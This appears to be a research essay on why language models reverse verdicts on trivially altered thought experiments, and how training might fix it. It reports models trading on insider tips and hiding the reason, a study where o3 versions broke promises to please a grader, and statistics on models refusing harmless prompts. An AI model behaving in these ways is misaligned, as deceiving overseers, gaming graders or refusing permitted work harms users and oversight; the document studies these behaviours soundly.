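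The trial would have been more informative if the author had also asked, in the same form, whether the answer would change if the box were red. A model that changed its answer for the smaller prize but not for the red box would have shown that it was responding to more than the hint in the question.

### An insider-trading scenario

Researchers have made many irrelevant edits to one safety scenario, but it tests what a model does rather than what it concludes about an argument. The model acts as an automated trader for a company in financial trouble. It receives a tip about a secret merger, along with a reminder that management would disapprove of using it. Researchers published the scenario in 2024 after finding that GPT-4 would trade on the tip and hide the reason. A model can correctly identify insider trading as illegal and still do it in this scenario.

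In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) tested whether superficial changes affect how often models break the law. They tried 36 variations on seven models, with 300 runs of each. The variations changed names, punctuation, sentence structure and minor numbers. In three of the models, the highest and lowest rates of illegal trading were 70 to 88 percentage points apart. The Claude and GPT models almost never traded illegally, whatever the wording.

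The company's name is about as irrelevant as any detail changed in this literature. Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 77% of runs when the company had its original name, WhiteStone Inc., compared with 43% for Meridian Partners, 53% for Granite Capital and 88% for Phoenix Asset Management. Each figure comes from 300 runs and has a margin of error of at most about 6 points, so chance can't explain the differences.

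These changes are far too large to dismiss as random variation between runs. Two of the new names made illegal trading less common and one made it more common. If Llama had treated every edit as a trick, the changes would all have gone in the same direction. It seems to have responded to the names themselves, perhaps because of what it associates with them.

The four models that broke the law did so more often with the published wording than they did on average with the edited versions. The same organisation, the Aithos Foundation, followed up on this in *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*. Researchers wrote 200 versions with the same meaning as the original, in four groups ranging from much shorter to much longer, and ran each version 100 times.

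Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the published text and in about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with slightly shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time.

These models showed less of the published behaviour when the text was further from the published version, as over-correction predicts. Memory is a simpler explanation. The models may have learned the scenario together with reports of an AI system that broke the law, and may repeat that behaviour when the text is close enough to the original. Over-correction seems less likely because it requires a model to recognise the scenario and notice a change, yet the illegal behaviour nearly disappeared in the versions that looked least like the original.

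Length could also be part of the cause. Llama 2, an older model, broke the law more often as the text approached its published length and continued to do so in much longer versions. The published text did not stand out from others of similar length. The shortest versions may also have lost some of the pressure the original puts on the trader, which would reduce illegal trading whether or not the model remembered the scenario.

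## Why might a model learn that every change matters, and what could correct it?

A model could learn to over-correct from published altered puzzles, from the conventions of ordinary conversation, or from training that rewards whatever a grader prefers. These explanations lead to different predictions, but nobody appears to have tested them on altered thought experiments. The remedy with the best evidence is training on both edits that reverse the conclusion and edits that leave it unchanged, though all of that evidence comes from other tasks.

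### Published alterations usually change the answer

People who publish an altered version of a famous puzzle usually change the answer, because a version with the old answer is less interesting. All 30 altered riddles from Fascendini and colleagues have a new intended answer, and the variants in *PHANTOM RECALL* and PuzzleTrivial are designed to have one too. A model trained on such collections could learn to expect a new answer whenever it recognises an altered puzzle.

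Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 95% of the altered puzzles in a model's training data have a new answer, which makes the prior odds of a reversal 19 to 1. The model then reads that the opaque box is red, and its reading of the text favours "irrelevant" over "reversing" by 10 to 1. The new odds of a reversal are:

19 × 1/10 = 1.9

Odds of 1.9 to 1 are a probability of 1.9/2.9, or about 66%. The model's reading clearly supported the right conclusion, but the model still assigns a reversal the higher probability and takes both boxes. The table shows how this probability depends on the share of altered puzzles whose answer changes and on how clear the reading is.

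| Share with a new answer | Belief in a reversal if the reading favours irrelevance by 10 to 1 | Belief in a reversal if it does so by 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 16% |
| 80% | 29% | 4% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |

The model in the first row reasons correctly from what it has seen, but it goes wrong when it applies that experience where most changes are harmless, as they might be in a routine safety review. A model that had mostly seen harmless changes would make recall errors instead. If only 5% of alterations changed the answer, a reading that favoured a reversal by 10 to 1 would leave the model 34% confident that the answer had reversed.

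Some evidence suggests that models learn expectations like this. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training only on solvable problems, the models gave that reply less often than before, and they gave it to at most 2% of the unsolvable problems in the researchers' own test. When 10% of the training problems were unsolvable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of "I don't know" replies on those test problems rose from 2% to 90%, while its accuracy on a set of school problems fell from 90% to 85%. Some of the increase may have come from the model getting better at noticing missing information, rather than from a changed expectation.

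The main evidence against this hypothesis is that models from 2025 and early 2026 mostly gave the original answer to altered puzzles. If they had learned that alterations change the answer, they should have made the opposite mistake. Some published collections also contain only alterations that leave the answer the same. *Fragile Reasoning*, for example, keeps the answer the same in all 677 of its pairs. However, a model could learn one expectation for ordinary school problems like these and another for famous puzzles.

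If this hypothesis is right, over-correction should be most common on puzzles with many published variants, such as the Monty Hall problem, and less common on the off-switch game.

### People usually mention details that matter

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant and to say no more than necessary. So if someone retelling Newcomb's problem mentions that the box is red, the listener has reason to wonder whether the color matters. A model trained on human writing may well have learned the same convention.

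Some suspicion is therefore reasonable. A careful reader would look for a way the colour could matter, find none, and keep the verdict, perhaps adding that the red paint seems irrelevant. A reader over-corrects by reversing the verdict despite finding no connection.

The human evidence suggests that people can usually tell when a question has no trick. The adults in the study by Fascendini and colleagues got most of the altered riddles right, even though these were mixed with real riddles. The paper also cites work by Chu and colleagues in which children aged three to seven gradually learned to tell trick questions from straightforward ones. One trick question was how a driver could see a cow on an unlit road with no moon and the headlights off (it is daytime). Neither study tested whether people keep the same answer when an irrelevant detail is added to a problem, so they don't show how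 often people over-correct. Giving people the same edited thought experiments as the models would show how much suspicion the wording itself causes.

Adding more descriptive detail could distinguish this explanation from the previous one. If the text also describes the curtains, the table and the weather, the red box no longer stands out. A model that follows conversational convention should then become less suspicious, but a model that has learned to distrust altered puzzles should not, because the added detail makes the puzzle look even more altered. The conversational explanation also predicts similar errors on unfamiliar cases, such as the case of the captain deciding whether to claim a fuel refund.

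### The model may be answering for a grader

A post in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter suggests asking whether a model would do better on a question if it knew it was being tested. Knowing this doesn't help anyone solve a physics problem, but it might help with an altered thought experiment, even though the question has a correct answer, because test writers so often alter a puzzle to change its conclusion.

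The post argues that a model can respond to the signs of a test without consciously recognising one. Its example is a traveller who asks whether to book an elephant trek or visit an elephant sanctuary. Animal advocates write most of the text comparing the two, so a model can recommend the sanctuary by continuing a familiar pattern. An altered Newcomb's problem could likewise trigger the pattern "altered puzzle, new answer". The post is an opinion piece, and it calls part of its evidence, a correlation across six models, weak.

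There is stronger evidence that training can teach models to please graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies' documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other copies' documents said the reverse. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and completing a coding task.

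The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more than the earlier version's on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

These results concern honesty and coding, not altered thought experiments. Højmark and colleagues also show a transcript in which a model treats a stated grader preference as a trap and does the opposite. This resembles the suspicion behind over-correction, but they selected the transcript by hand, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

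Their method could directly test whether models over-correct to get a grader's approval. One copy of a model would be trained on documents describing graders who reward noticing when a conclusion has changed, and another on documents describing graders who reward keeping a conclusion that still holds. Both sets should present the same share of edits as reversing the conclusion, so that the copies don't also learn different expectations about the puzzles. If the first copy then reversed its verdict after irrelevant edits much more often than the second, seeking the grader's approval would be a likely cause.

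### Training only on edits that change the answer

One way to make a model attend to relevant details is to train it on pairs of texts that differ only in those details. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, with no unnecessary changes. An older type of neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79% on originals and 56% on edited reviews. After training on both, it scored about 82% on originals and 92% on edited reviews.

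Every edit in this dataset changes the label, but the edits go in both directions, so knowing that a review has been edited doesn't reveal its label, whereas knowing that a famous thought experiment has been edited would. Models can often detect editing, though. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the language model BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detecting a change to a famous text is probably easier.

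Later studies found that training on such edits can make a model focus too narrowly on the kinds of change it has seen. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Models trained on edits that inserted words scored 55% on edits involving negation, while models trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69%. Accuracy on a different dataset improved when they included more types of edit without adding examples. A model trained only on versions of Newcomb's problem that lower the predictor's accuracy could similarly learn to check that number and overlook an edit that lets the predictor watch the choice.

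This kind of training can also increase false alarms. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained models to detect sexism and hate speech, then tested them on posts that mention gender or identity. Adding edited examples to the training data cut the share of sexist posts that a BERT model missed from 64% to 33%, but raised the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged from 16% to 37%. The model's signal-detection sensitivity (d′), which measures how well it separates sexist posts from harmless ones, rose only from about 0.64 to 0.77. Its criterion (c), the threshold for flagging a post, fell from about 0.68 to −0.05, so most of the change came from flagging more posts of both kinds.

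On a separate test of hate speech, however, the same kind of training reduced both errors. Misses fell from 35% to 13% and false alarms from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues recommend a mixture of edit types because it reduced false alarms without lowering overall performance.

A more recent study shows that a strong result on edits that reverse the verdict can leave the same doubt. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to check claims against evidence. In one example, an edit raises the US unemployment rate in a true claim from 3.5% to 6%, which makes the claim false. When trained only on unedited claims, the model was right on 9% of such edits. Adding six types of edited claims to the training raised this to 98%, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4 Pro without special training.

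About 90% of the edited claims in Aarnes and Setty's test data are false, compared with 70% of the originals. If the training data had a similar mix, a model could have learned to call any edited claim false and still have scored 100% on the edits that made true claims false. They therefore also tested edits that keep a true claim true. They report that accuracy on these edits can fall, but attribute the loss to the unedited training examples rather than the edited ones.

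### Training on both kinds of edit

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that safety filters changed their judgements when someone paraphrased the text, and that training them to be consistent across paraphrases reduced this. But a model trained only on edits that shouldn't change its answer may develop the opposite problem and ignore changes that matter.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022), Chen, Ji and Evans measured this trade-off on the sentence task that Joshi and He used. They replaced words with synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, or with an antonym, which should usually change it. The table shows their results for BERT. The error columns give the share of items for which a deliberate search found a swap that fooled the model, so ordinary swaps would cause fewer errors.

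| Training | Answer wrongly changed after synonyms | Answer wrongly kept after an antonym | Accuracy on unedited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% | 84.0% |
| Synonyms only | 11% | 63% | 83.8% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 26% | 34% | 84.7% |

Training on both synonym and antonym edits reduced both errors without lowering accuracy on unedited items. The model learned to represent a sentence as similar to its synonym version and different from its antonym version. This training protected less against synonym swaps than training on synonyms alone, so there is still some trade-off.

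*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, describes a way to train reward models with an explicit label for differences that don't matter. Reward models score other models' answers during training. Some of the training pairs differed in a quality such as factual accuracy, and the reward model had to prefer the better answer. Other pairs were labelled as ties. In the main version of the method, each tie matched two answers with an unrelated question, so neither answer was useful.

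For a tie, the training penalty depends on the difference Δ between the two scores:

penalty = −½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

Here σ converts the difference into a probability that one answer is better. The penalty is smallest when Δ is zero, so the reward model learns to score the two answers equally. Every version that included ties did better than the version without them. With one base model, the full method raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 81% to 88%.

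The same approach could work for thought experiments, though nobody appears to have tried it. Edits that reverse the conclusion would teach the model to change its verdict, and inert and below-threshold edits would teach it to keep its verdict and its confidence. The training set would need many base cases and many types of edit, and the test should use cases outside that set. Otherwise the model might learn only which details of Newcomb's problem matter.

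### What research on false refusals suggests

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. This resembles over-correction, because in both cases the model reacts to a warning sign without checking whether it matters in context.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. For example, asking how to kill a Python process is safe, while asking how to kill a person is not. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, and GPT-4 refused 6.4%. These models are now old, but the design is still useful because a model that refuses everything passes on the unsafe prompts and fails on the safe ones.

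System prompts had a large effect. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 refused 14% of the safe prompts. Adding a safety prompt to a Mistral model reduced unsafe answers but raised full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%. Warnings about flawed problems have a similar drawback.

The more recent *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces false refusals to a similarity that models learn between harmful prompts and prompts that only seem harmful. Training the model to separate the two reduced false refusals with little apparent loss of safety or general ability.

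*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce refusals of harmless requests without any training. The method compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without an extreme safety prompt to measure how strongly the prompt pushes the model towards refusing, then adds or removes that push depending on the request. On average, it cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. Researchers could try the same with a prompt that insists every altered puzzle is a trick, and remove the push it creates towards a new verdict. They would still need a way to decide when to remove it, since doing so every time could bring back recall errors.

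### Naming the premise before answering

Another untested proposal is to have the model name the premises that support the usual verdict and state whether the edit changed any of them before answering. For the red box, the model would write that the evidential verdict depends on the predictor's accuracy and the two prizes, none of which changed. In the Bayesian example, if this step made the reading ten times clearer, the belief in a reversal would fall from 66% to 16%.

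Asking "Which premise has changed?" implies that one has, so a more neutral prompt is "Has any premise the verdict depends on changed?" Researchers should use the same prompt on unaltered cases and on cases where an edit does reverse the verdict, to check that the prompt doesn't just make models keep the usual verdict.

Work on false refusals offers some indirect support. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into a statement that the model won't help and an explanation of why. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests, and this rarely compromised safety. By analogy, training examples for altered puzzles might work better if they explained how the edit affects the argument instead of opening with "the usual answer is wrong here".

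There are also reasons for doubt. When the safe prompts in *XSTest* mentioned a video game or a sport, Llama 2 usually identified the harmless context but still refused. A model could likewise label the colour irrelevant and still reverse its verdict. Including altered examples in the prompt can also reduce a model's accuracy. *NumPert* (2025), an earlier study of edited numerical claims, found that a prompt containing examples with changed answers made Qwen and Gemini models less accurate on true claims that remained true after an edit.

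### Letting the model say that a change is irrelevant

A simpler idea is to offer "this change does not matter" as an answer, so that a model can acknowledge the red paint without treating it as important. Nobody seems to have reported results for this option on altered thought experiments, and the experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that offering it may not be enough. Their models could always answer "I don't know", but after training that never rewarded that answer, they gave it for fewer unsolvable problems.

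A model could also choose the option every time, which would be correct for every inert edit and wrong for every edit that reverses the conclusion. The model should therefore have to give a verdict as well, and graders should score the two separately. If a model takes one box in the original and both boxes in the edited version, it has still over-corrected, even if it answers that the paint doesn't matter.

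### Keeping a balanced test from being learned

A published set of balanced pairs could end up in training data. A model might then memorise the answers, or learn patterns in how the pairs were written, for instance that changing a colour never affects the conclusion and changing a probability always does. Either way, it could have a very low false-alarm rate on the published test and still over-correct elsewhere.

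Writing new items makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised answers. For Newcomb's problem, a program can choose new prizes and use the formula (a + b) / 2b, where a is the smaller prize and b the larger, to find the predictor accuracy at which the evidential verdict changes. With prizes of $2,000 and $50,000, the threshold is 52%, so lowering the accuracy from 95% to 70% doesn't change the verdict, but lowering it to 50% does. New numbers don't protect against learned habits, so people also have to write new kinds of edit, including some that look important but don't affect the verdict.

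Designers can also keep some items hidden. If they split the items at random into a public and a hidden set, the two sets should be about equally difficult. A model that reverses its verdict after 2% of the public inert edits and 15% of the hidden ones has probably learned the public set. Hidden items don't stay secret forever, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. Designers should replace the hidden items regularly and publish the old ones so other researchers can check the labels.

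The proportion of reversing edits should vary between releases, because a model could learn a fixed proportion. Base cases also shouldn't all have exactly one reversing and one inert edit, because a model that has seen one could then work out the other by elimination.

Researchers could also test the first hypothesis by showing a model five solved examples before each question. In one condition, the edit would reverse the conclusion in four of the examples, and in the other, it would do so in only one. A model that checks the premises should give the same verdict in both conditions, while a model that relies on how often edits change the answer should reverse more verdicts in the first.
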